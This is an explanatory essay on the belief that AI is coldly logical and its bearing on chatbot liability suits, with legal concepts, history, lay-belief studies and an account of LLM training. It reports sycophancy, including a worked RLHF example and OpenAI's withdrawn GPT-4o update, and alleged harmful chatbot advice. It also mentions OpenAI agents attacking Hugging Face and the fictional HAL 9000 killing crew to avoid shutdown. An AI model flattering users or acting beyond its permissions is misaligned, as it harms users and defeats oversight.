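# The belief that AI is coldly logical and its influence on liability debates

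## The belief and the legal questions it touches

People who believe that artificial intelligence is coldly logical think it decides by reason and rule, and so makes no errors, favours no one, and has no feelings or desires. This belief matters in law because families, and later state governments, have been suing chatbot makers in American courts since October 2024 over suicides, delusions, overdoses and bad medical advice. Judges and jurors in those cases may have to decide what an ordinary person expects of a chatbot, how much it was reasonable to trust one, and who should pay when that trust leads to harm. They will bring their own assumptions about AI to these questions, as the users who were harmed brought theirs to the chatbots.

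Psychologists call such a picture a lay theory, an informal and often unstated explanation that people use to predict and judge how something behaves. A gambler who keeps playing a slot machine because he thinks it is "due" has a lay theory of slot machines, and he can lose money by acting on it even if he has never put it into words. The lay theory that AI runs on pure reason can be called the logical-machine belief.

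### The five claims

The belief combines five claims about AI: that it is accurate, impartial, rule-following, unfeeling, and without motives of its own. Some of these can be true of a machine while others are false, as even simple devices show, but people can easily infer one from another, for instance that AI must be accurate because it has no feelings.

A bathroom scale that reads two kilos light treats everyone alike, follows a fixed rule, and has no feelings or desires, but every reading is wrong. A system can also be accurate overall without being impartial. A lender's scoring formula may predict repayment well on the whole and still mark down everyone from certain postcodes, including people who have never missed a payment.

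"Rule-following" here means that a person wrote, in advance, the instruction that produces the result. Software that learned to spot melanomas from thousands of labelled photographs may be right nearly every time, though no programmer ever wrote down what a melanoma looks like. A judge can pity a defendant and still sentence him exactly as the statute requires, so emotion does not rule out accuracy or fairness, nor does its absence guarantee them. A chess program plays every game towards checkmate but has no feelings about winning. Whether such an aim counts as a "motive" depends partly on how the word is defined, but the program's lack of feelings does not settle the question.

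### The rival belief

Other people, or the same people at other times, see a chatbot as a kind of person who understands them, cares about them and is on their side. Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental states or traits to something that is not human. Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity worker, came to treat OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as an "AI brother", according to his lawyers' account in Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

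The same person can see AI as both a calculator and a companion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) concerns Samuel Nelson, a student who, according to his family, overdosed after following the chatbot's advice on mixing drugs. A statement on the case reads, "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today," which condemns the chatbot as one would a culprit. The next sentence is about Nelson's trust in the chatbot and the false information it gave him, a complaint one might make about a reference book.

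In the petition behind the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' counsel object on the first page to mannerisms that convey "human-like empathy", and on the fourth they list "lack of empathy" among the product's dangers. These complaints can be consistent, since someone can reasonably object to a convincing imitation of sympathy with nothing behind it. But a reader cannot tell from one phrase in a filing how its writer views AI.

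### The legal terms, in one invented case

Suppose Ruth, a bookkeeper, wakes with a pain low on her right side and a slight fever. She types her symptoms into the chatbot on her pharmacy chain's website. The chain rents the underlying model from another firm, the developer. The chain is the deployer, meaning the company that offers an AI system to users, whether or not it built the model. The chatbot answers that a stomach bug is the most likely cause. By evening the pain is worse. Ruth writes that she would much rather not spend the night in an emergency room, and the chatbot replies that waiting sounds sensible and that it hopes she feels better soon. Small grey type under the text box reads "AI can make mistakes". Her sister tells her to see a doctor. Ruth waits two days, her appendix bursts, and she spends three weeks in hospital.

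Real plaintiffs have made similar allegations. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice caused him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lung), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

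**Negligence** is carelessness that causes harm. Ruth would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that she was harmed as a result. The question is about the company's conduct, including whether it ever tested the chatbot on the symptoms of appendicitis and whether other customers had complained. Much depends on what the company could have foreseen. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Foreseeability looks different in the seven federal suits over the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where families allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter although her account had been flagged for planning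 gun violence, as Michigan Public (2026) reported.

A **design defect** is a flaw in how the maker planned the product. The claim often falls under strict liability, under which Ruth would not have to prove that anyone was careless. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes how the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at twenty-three, have pleaded the two usual tests against OpenAI. They allege that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer, feasible designs existed. Ruth's safer design might be a filter that tells any user who reports a fever with pain low on the right side to see a doctor that day. The filter would sit in the product wrapper, the ordinary software around a model.

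Strict liability applies only to products, however, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT in the California cases as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have typically seen software that way, Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. In May 2025, Anne Conway in Florida, the one federal judge to rule on the point in a chatbot death case, treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. Under that approach, Ruth's lawyer would do better to base the claim on the missing filter than on the sentence about the stomach bug.

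**Failure to warn** is liability for not telling users about a risk the maker knew or should have known about. The grey type is a warning of sorts, but Ruth would call it too general to be useful, because it didn't say that the chatbot might miss a surgical emergency or that it tended to go along with what she hoped to hear.

**Causation** could defeat her case even if the rest of it succeeded. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims in the current suits to depend largely on this. Ruth disliked hospitals and had already ignored her sister. She might have stayed at home even without the chatbot, or her appendix might have burst before a surgeon could reach it.

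The last issue is **comparative fault**, under which jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault and the victim's compensation is reduced by the victim's share. If they value Ruth's loss at $200,000 and put 30 percent of the fault on her, she collects $140,000. In California, a plaintiff who is 60 percent at fault still recovers 40 percent of the loss, but in Florida, since 2023, a plaintiff more than half at fault in a negligence case generally recovers nothing, so a juror's sense of how foolish it was to believe a chatbot can decide the case.

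### Where each claim enters

The accuracy claim bears most directly on comparative fault. Jurors who think computers get facts right will find Ruth's trust natural and assign her a smaller share. The same belief raises what an ordinary consumer expects, which helps her on design defect. It also makes a proper warning more valuable, because she did not already know of the risk. The belief may well cost the company money for these reasons, but it could also help the company if jurors who are sure of the machine suspect that Ruth described her symptoms badly. In the suits that eight states filed in October 2026, the accuracy claim is itself part of the dispute. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general allege OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

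A user's belief that a chatbot is impartial matters to both causation and comparative fault. Ruth told the chatbot which answer she wanted before it gave its second reply. If she took that reply for a disinterested second opinion, it probably did more to keep her at home than if she had realised the chatbot was just agreeing with her. Sycophancy is the technical term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If a company knows of this tendency, failure to warn is also relevant.

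The rule-following claim matters mainly for design defect, and for the part of negligence that concerns what a careful company would have done. If every answer came from a line of code that somebody wrote, then somebody wrote the line behind the bad answer, and a safer design would only require rewriting it. National Law Review doubts that the standard analysis fits, because no specific programming lies behind a specific output. It cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on how little developers can say about why a model produces one word rather than another. A company could still be liable, because Ruth's filter is an ordinary rule that a programmer could write, and training and testing are choices too.

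People's beliefs about whether a chatbot feels anything affect how they want it designed. Someone who blames a chatbot's harm on coldness will want it to respond better to distress, while someone who blames false warmth will want it to sound less human. Both can present their preference as the safer alternative that a design-defect claim needs. The issue also arises in failure-to-warn claims. According to McGuireWoods, Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT's human-like manner concealed its limitations.

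That leaves motive, which bears on negligence and on the prior question of whom to blame. If the machine has no purposes, blame falls directly on the people who built it, sold it or used it. But a company can describe the harm as the machine's own doing if jurors come to think that it had purposes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has tried to block that argument in a case about a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI chose to run its tests.

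### The litigation in December 2026

The belief could affect a judgment in any of these ways, but no verdict yet shows that it has. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a docket summary on a wellness app's website, found that as of 25 October no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Moen relied on federal dockets and attorneys general's own sites, which offer little evidence about the state courts, where much of the litigation is. But the San Francisco cases were still undecided on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* appeared.

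Those cases form the main group of private suits. On 3 February 2026 a California Superior Court judge ordered twelve suits against OpenAI to proceed together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination puts cases with common questions before one judge but keeps them separate. OpenAI supported the move, and two of the plaintiffs opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, most of them pleading strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

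On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint links ChatGPT to mass shootings and suicides, and the state wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts, but they shared counsel and their complaints have long identical passages. Their main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix summarize it, is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. Such a case depends on what the company told the public, so any one user's fault matters much less than it would in Ruth's case. In November, California sued over the Hugging Face attack, claiming public nuisance (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

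The litigation against Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, went furthest before it stopped. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and Judge Conway let most of her claims go forward. The parties gave notice of a settlement on 7 January 2026, the terms of which are not on the docket. Garcia's case was dismissed with prejudice on 15 October, which bars her from bringing it again. According to Moen, three other family suits against the company also ended in settlements and dismissals that month. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had by then entered bankruptcy and put itself up for sale.

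Suits against social media companies raise many of the same product arguments as the newer chatbot cases and are further along. Plaintiffs won verdicts over harm to minors in New Mexico and California state courts in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes. Garcia's might have been the first chatbot case to reach a jury.

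## Where the image came from and who holds it now

Jurors in the first chatbot trial will arrive with ideas about thinking machines, some of which date from 1946, when newspapers introduced the public to large electronic computers.

### The electronic brain

In February of that year, reporters came to the University of Pennsylvania to see ENIAC, a 30-ton calculator that engineers there had built for the Army. The mathematician Arthur Burks pushed a button, and the machine added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then worked out the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to reach its target. People with desk calculators needed three days for the same job.

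Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, analysed 48 newspaper and journal articles about the machine, mainly through their headlines. The words "brain" and "robot" recurred, and writers repeatedly described ENIAC as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. The Los Alamos Times wrote that it did the work of a human calculator "without a single one of many mistakes he might make". Writers therefore claimed accuracy for the machine from the start, but they also described it as a person, with other papers calling it a "Mechanical Quiz Kid" and a "Mechanical Einstein".

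Some of the people who knew the machine best tried to correct this. John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told a high-school student that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", and that somebody had to decide which arithmetic it should do. When the London Times ran the headline "An Electronic Brain", the British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to complain. Martin mostly blames the press for ignoring such objections. IEEE Spectrum puts more of the blame on the engineers, who presented ENIAC as an autonomous, intelligent machine and kept the six women who operated it out of sight. These accounts are compatible, and the second helps explain why the image was convincing, since a machine looks much more autonomous when nobody can see the people giving it instructions.

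Scientists also encouraged the comparison. In Time's *The Thinking Machine*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compares the brain to a computing machine, and the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch says it is one. Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine*, studied articles on AI from the 1950s to the early 1970s in Scientific American and New Scientist, whose readers included many scientists and engineers. They found a myth forming there too, about a machine that would perfectly simulate the human mind.

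It is harder to show what ordinary readers made of all this. Martin argues that the headlines shaped public attitudes for decades, but the earliest survey she cites dates from 1963, when people already had other sources of ideas about computers. In that survey and others up to 1991, a significant number of people saw computers as "awesome thinking machines". They agreed, for example, that computers were rather strange and frightening and that there was no limit to what computers could do.

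Many people also had a humbler view of computers. In a survey published in Creative Computing (1976), 80 percent of adults but only 57 percent of young people agreed that computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. Manufacturers had reasons to prefer this view. According to an article from Penn State, the idea of a mechanical brain made workers so anxious about their jobs that the industry ran a publicity campaign against it, including testimony before Congress.

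### Programs made of rules

The image lasted partly because it was a fair description of many AI programs. Mycin, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics, contained several hundred rules that its makers wrote with the help of specialists. One rule was roughly that if the bacteria came from a normally sterile part of the body and probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence that they belong to a group called Bacteroides. The program started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that could establish it, and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules needed. A doctor who doubted the result could ask to see the rules behind it.

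Most of the belief that AI is coldly logical holds for a program like Mycin, which followed written rules and had no feelings or desires. It was also impartial in one respect, since patients with the same test results got the same recommendation however they behaved towards the doctor.

Mycin was far from infallible. In a study published in 1979, outside specialists compared its treatment plans with those of Stanford physicians and found about 65 percent of the program's plans acceptable, a slightly higher share than for the physicians' plans.

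People also saw a mind in programs that followed explicit rules. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by using simple written patterns to turn a user's statements into questions. Someone who typed that she was unhappy might be asked how long she had been unhappy. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that people confided in it, including some who knew how it worked. A large language model works differently from earlier rule-based programs, since nobody writes the rules that produce its sentences, but people can still see it as coldly logical or confide in it.

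### HAL 9000 and Data

*The rise and demise of the electronic brain* describes the electronic brains of film and television as computers that could solve impossibly difficult problems from very little information and spoke in a stilted, terse or monotone way. Many also had quirks of character.

The best-known example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL tells an interviewer, in a calm and pleasant voice, that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. It then predicts that a part will fail, but the part turns out to be sound. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, HAL kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues. As the survivor shuts it down, it says it is afraid. HAL makes a mistake, acts on its own motives and claims to feel fear, though a viewer who remembers its voice may still think of it as the model of a cold,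 logical machine.

Data, the android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), fits the belief better. He calculates faster than anyone on the ship, treats his colleagues fairly and, for most of the story, has no emotions. But even Data has an ambition to become more human.

It is uncertain whether such characters taught people to see AI as logical. A study of lay beliefs described below suggests that fiction contributed, but its experiments did not test this. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Only 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including *2001* and *The Terminator*, while 29 percent named chatbots. That doesn't rule out an influence, because people can absorb an idea from a film without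 naming the film first.

### Two older research ideas

Researchers were studying parts of the belief well before ChatGPT. In 2008 the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar described the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut that leads people to assume that whatever a machine produces is objective and accurate. For example, a reader might think a news page is less biased because an algorithm chose the stories, without asking what the algorithm was built to favour.

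The perfect automation schema is a narrower idea from research on people working with automated aids. In the early 2000s, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect such aids to perform almost perfectly, so errors stand out and trust can collapse after a few of them. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues later separated these high expectations from all-or-none thinking, the view that an automated system either works or is useless.

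This could matter in a courtroom. Ruth, the bookkeeper in the invented case above, would show the jury one disastrous answer about her appendix. A juror with an all-or-none view of machines might take it as proof that the product was broken, while another would want to know how often the chatbot got such questions right. Nobody seems to have tested this on jurors in a chatbot case.

Neither idea deals much with feelings or motives. The most direct evidence on those comes from a recent set of experiments on how people think AI makes decisions.

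### Reason against feeling

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, 2026) reports three experiments with participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. In Study 1A, 100 people each completed a sentence about what either a typical AI or a typical person would base decisions on, using a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason).

A scale like that doesn't let people answer that a decision-maker relies heavily on both reason and feeling, so in Study 1B the researchers asked 101 people to rate the two separately, for both an AI and a person. They subtracted the reason score from the feeling score, giving an index from −8 (all reason) to +8 (all feeling). Study 2 used the same kind of index for an opponent in a game.

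| Study | Measure | AI: mean (SD) | Person: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 = feeling, 9 = reason | 8.35 (0.86) | 4.33 (1.48) |
| 1B | Feeling minus reason | −5.78 (2.16) | +1.68 (2.42) |
| 2 | Feeling minus reason | −1.27 (4.52) | +1.48 (4.19) |

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. The paper also lists a separate effect size for each group, but these repeat the standard deviations, so the means and SDs are a safer guide.

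In Study 1A, participants placed AI close to the logical end of the scale and largely agreed with one another. They placed people only slightly to the feeling side of the midpoint, so their view of AI was much more extreme. The same view of AI appeared in Study 1B, where participants could rate an AI high on both logic and feeling, which shows that the forced choice in Study 1A did not create it.

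The researchers used the word "typical" so that participants would answer from their general idea of AI and not from experience with a particular kind, such as one designed to express emotion. But they acknowledge that people may have understood the word in different ways. One participant might have pictured a chess program and another ChatGPT. The results are good evidence of a stereotype about AI in general, but weaker evidence of what someone thinks about a chatbot that has just sympathised with them.

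Study 2 tested whether the belief affects behaviour. Participants played one round of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The researchers told participants that their opponent was either another participant or a recently developed AI. In fact, everyone received the same offer of 10 cents out of a dollar.

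A player who cares only about money should accept, because 10 cents is better than nothing, but people often refuse offers that seem unfair. Of the 626 participants in the analysis, 49.2 percent accepted the offer from an AI and 37.5 percent accepted it from a human. The researchers took this as a sign that people become more coolly rational when they think their opponent is rational.

The ratings in Study 2 give some reason for doubt. Participants still thought the AI relied more on reason than on feeling, but its index was only −1.27, against −5.78 in Study 1B, while the index for humans hardly changed. Answers about the AI also varied so much that a good number of participants must have rated it as driven more by feeling. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. For example, participants in Study 1B rated an AI and a person side by side, which may have exaggerated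 the contrast, while those in Study 2 rated a single opponent that had just made them a mean offer. Whatever the explanation, the stereotype was much weaker when people judged a particular AI that had done something to them, which is closer to what a juror has to do.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis to test whether the type of opponent affected the choice to accept by changing participants' beliefs about how the opponent decides. The results were consistent with this, but participants rated their opponent after they had made their choice. Someone who had just taken 10 cents from an AI might have justified it by deciding that the AI was being rational. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and suggest measuring the belief a few days before the game.

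People may also accept more unfair offers from an AI because they don't expect a machine to follow norms of fairness, or because they feel less insulted when they think nobody meant anything by the offer. Nor is a refusal necessarily emotional, since a person can calmly decide to punish unfairness. The experiment shows that people treat an unfair offer differently when it comes from an AI, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to a belief that AI is rational.

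### How people think a chatbot answers

Many people think AI retrieves stored answers rather than reasoning. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the public data. Asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, 45 percent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28 percent chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The other 6 percent believed a human in the background writes each reply.

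Respondents also answered a separate question about how AI learns to write. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for it, an answer more common among older people. This is almost exactly the rule-following claim, and it would have been roughly right about Mycin.

The database answer suggests that people can believe chatbots are accurate without believing they reason well, if they think someone has stored the right answer and the machine can find it. Mishra worries that this belief leads to unwarranted trust, which is plausible, though the poll did not measure whether people who chose the database answer trusted chatbots more. Using chatbots did not seem to help people understand them much. Among regular users, 44 percent chose the database and 27 percent chose word prediction, almost the same as in the whole sample. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to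 know that "hallucination" means AI making things up, at 49 percent against 52.

The poll may make the public look more confused than it is, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people, recruited through a London university, use Microsoft's Copilot to look up health information and plan a day out. Most pictured it as a search engine that runs a query and summarises the results. The researchers note that this is surprisingly close to how Copilot works, since it bases its replies on Bing search results. Copilot can still misreport what it finds, or cite a page that has nothing to do with the answer.

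One participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. It cited a page from a health service trust, which she took as a sign of reliability until the interviewer asked what the page was about. The page described a training course with "thyme" in its name, on talking to people in distress. Participants generally knew that chatbots make things up and said they would check anything important. But a citation was often enough to satisfy them, and many did not open it.

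Several participants doubted that Copilot was impartial, suspecting that advertisers could pay to have their links included or that Microsoft had programmed it to favour the company's own pages. But when the answers were poor, participants often blamed themselves for writing a bad prompt. Jurors who reason the same way may be more willing to put some of the blame on a user like Ruth.

In other polling from 2024, about two-thirds of American adults said they were not very or not at all confident that AI chatbots or search results would give them reliable, factual information (Fortune, 2024). One of them, Jim Duggan, used ChatGPT almost every day to draft marketing emails but would not have asked it about the coming election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said. He considered grammar and words concrete, unlike political judgment.

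Duggan's view shows that people can think of AI as a logical machine for some tasks and not others. Earlier experiments by Noah Castelo and colleagues, which Vijayakumar and colleagues cite, found that people expect AI to do better at objective tasks than at subjective ones. A medical question like Ruth's doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it has a correct answer but finding it takes judgment.

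### Minds in machines

Americans seem to see AI as more than a logical machine. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans to describe AI with a metaphor and collected more than 12,000 replies over a year. On the whole, the metaphors suggested something warm as well as competent, and they became warmer and more human-like during the year.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments on reason and feeling. A hotel receptionist can be friendly to a guest without caring about him, and people may see chatbots the same way. Researchers have to ask people directly to find out whether they think a friendly chatbot feels anything.

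In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate a mixture of AI systems, animals, objects and people on scales from 0 to 100, after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The ratings covered agency, the capacity to plan and act; experience, the capacity to feel; and moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong.

Participants rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock on experience, meaning the capacity to feel. The highest-scoring AI, a robotic puppy named Jennie, got 16.87, while an adult human got 96.93. These results support the view that most people regard AI as unfeeling. Participants rated AI systems higher on planning and acting, but still well below an adult human.

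The ratings for moral agency were higher. The researchers asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. ChatGPT scored about as high as a cat. Replika, a companion chatbot, and Wysa, a chatbot for mental health support, scored above every animal in the study except a chimpanzee. A self-driving Tesla scored about the same as the chimpanzee. People were evidently willing to give some moral responsibility to things they thought could hardly feel, so believing that machines are cold does not necessarily mean believing that only humans can be at fault.

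Averages can also obscure a sizeable minority. In a nationally representative survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, cited by Ladak and colleagues, 10 percent of Americans believed ChatGPT was sentient, and 20 percent believed at least one existing AI was. If jurors held these beliefs at the same rates, a jury of twelve would include, on average, about one person who thought ChatGPT could have good and bad experiences.

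Contact with the chatbot may raise that number. Another study they cite found that people rated ChatGPT higher for both agency and experience after reading just three short prompts and its replies. Participants in the 26-entity study saw no such exchanges. Jurors in a chatbot case may read hundreds of pages of them, including replies to someone in despair, so a survey about "AI" could be a poor guide to how jurors see the chatbot by the end of the trial.

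### From clever to good

People may also infer one supposed quality of AI from another. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants to test whether people who hear that an AI is very intelligent also expect it to be more moral. Philosophers of AI have long warned against assuming this. According to the orthogonality thesis, associated with Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, so you cannot infer its goals from its intelligence.

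In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whose intelligence was either very high or very low according to expert tests. They expected the more intelligent version of each to be more moral. In another study, participants read that a scientific breakthrough had suddenly made OmegaAI or Tom far more intelligent, and they raised their moral ratings more for the AI than for the man.

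A more intelligent agent might understand moral rules better and predict more accurately who will get hurt. Myers and Everett therefore separated this moral competence from moral motivation, which they measured by asking whether the agent would want to help others, avoid harm and be fair and impartial. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were.

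When Tom and OmegaAI became more intelligent in this narrower sense, participants expected both to care more about doing right, and the effect was about twice as large for OmegaAI. Perceived competence rose even more than perceived motivation, as one would expect. Participants also trusted the smarter OmegaAI considerably more, while their trust in Tom barely changed.

This is direct evidence that people who believe an AI is capable go on to infer that it is fair. The participants also readily attributed to OmegaAI a wish to help people, although its description didn't mention one, which counts against the idea that people see AI as having no motives. However, they were judging an imaginary machine, and many of them knew only what the experimenters had told them about it.

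Trusting the AI more did not consistently make people less afraid of it. In one study, greater intelligence made OmegaAI seem very slightly less dangerous, and in another it made no difference. But in the last of the nine studies, which asked participants directly how they expected the AI to change, they predicted it would become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

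## How a language model produces an answer

Researchers can examine real chatbots, unlike the imaginary OmegaAI. They know in detail how the software produces a reply, but much less about why it produces one reply rather than another. When Ruth types in her symptoms, the answer depends on training that ended months earlier and on software that runs in the seconds after she presses Enter.

### Pretraining

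Ruth's chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from text to assign a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. "Colosseum", for example, takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token's list can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. After the last layer, the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a simple formula turns the scores into probabilities.

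Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. Developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, which has to predict each token from the ones before it. Each prediction gets a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose a document contains the phrase "pain in the lower right abdomen" and the network has to predict "abdomen". If it gave that word a probability of 50 percent, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave 5 percent, the penalty is 3.0. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make such penalties smaller, and moves on to more text.

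In training, a network's penalty depends on how well it predicts what the writer wrote next, whether or not that text is true. Knowing facts helps, because medical textbooks mostly agree on details such as the location of the appendix. But the network also lowers its penalty by predicting that a forum user will repeat a popular myth about fevers. Programmers never write a rule for recognising appendicitis. Amodei quotes Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, who likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

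*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the finished weights as a lossy, biased compression of the training data. Many Americans wrongly imagine them as a database of exact answers. A model can reproduce famous or often-repeated passages word for word, but most of its output recombines patterns from many sources. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so Ruth's conversation won't change them unless the company later uses its logs for more training.

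### Fine-tuning and human approval

After pretraining, a model just continues text. It might follow Ruth's message with another paragraph of complaints about her stomach, as if completing a forum post. Developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, further training that changes the same weights.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model to respond to prompts. OpenAI first trains the model on good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is a prediction of which answer human raters would prefer.

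RLHF can produce sycophancy. Suppose Ruth tells a model that she would rather not go to the emergency room, and the model has two possible replies. One agrees that she can wait, and the other tells her to go anyway. At first, the model is equally likely to give either. Raters who compare the two prefer the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder.

A common way to turn comparisons into rewards, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference in reward as the logarithm of the odds. The odds here are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so the agreeing reply earns ln(1.5), or about 0.405, more than the other. Training then looks for the probability *p* of agreeing that earns the most reward on average. Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, because training can otherwise drift towards strange text that happens to score well. With a penalty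 weight of 0.1, and the other reply's reward set at zero, training tries to maximise

0.405*p* − 0.1 × [*p* ln(*p*/0.5) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.5)]

The part in square brackets measures how far the new probabilities are from the original 50–50. The whole expression is largest when ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) equals 0.405 divided by 0.1, or about 4.05. The odds of agreeing are then nearly 58 to 1, so *p* is about 98 percent, leaving 2 percent for the reply that sends Ruth to hospital.

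The raters had only a modest preference for agreement, but the model now agrees almost every time. How often it agrees depends heavily on the penalty weight. At 0.5 the model would agree 69 percent of the time, and at 1 it would agree 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. The example shows that training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong tendency to agree, even if no rater meant to reward flattery. It doesn't show how often an actual chatbot agrees with people, because real training also covers many other prompts, includes rewards for accuracy and may stop well short of the optimum.

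### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

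OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of early users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software places before a conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day.

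This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and no experiment separated the effect of the thumbs data from the rest. But it is a plausible real case of what happens in the invented example. Such a fault is easy to miss when users' approval is one of the measures of success, as it was at OpenAI, because a model trained too far toward winning approval can score well on that measure.

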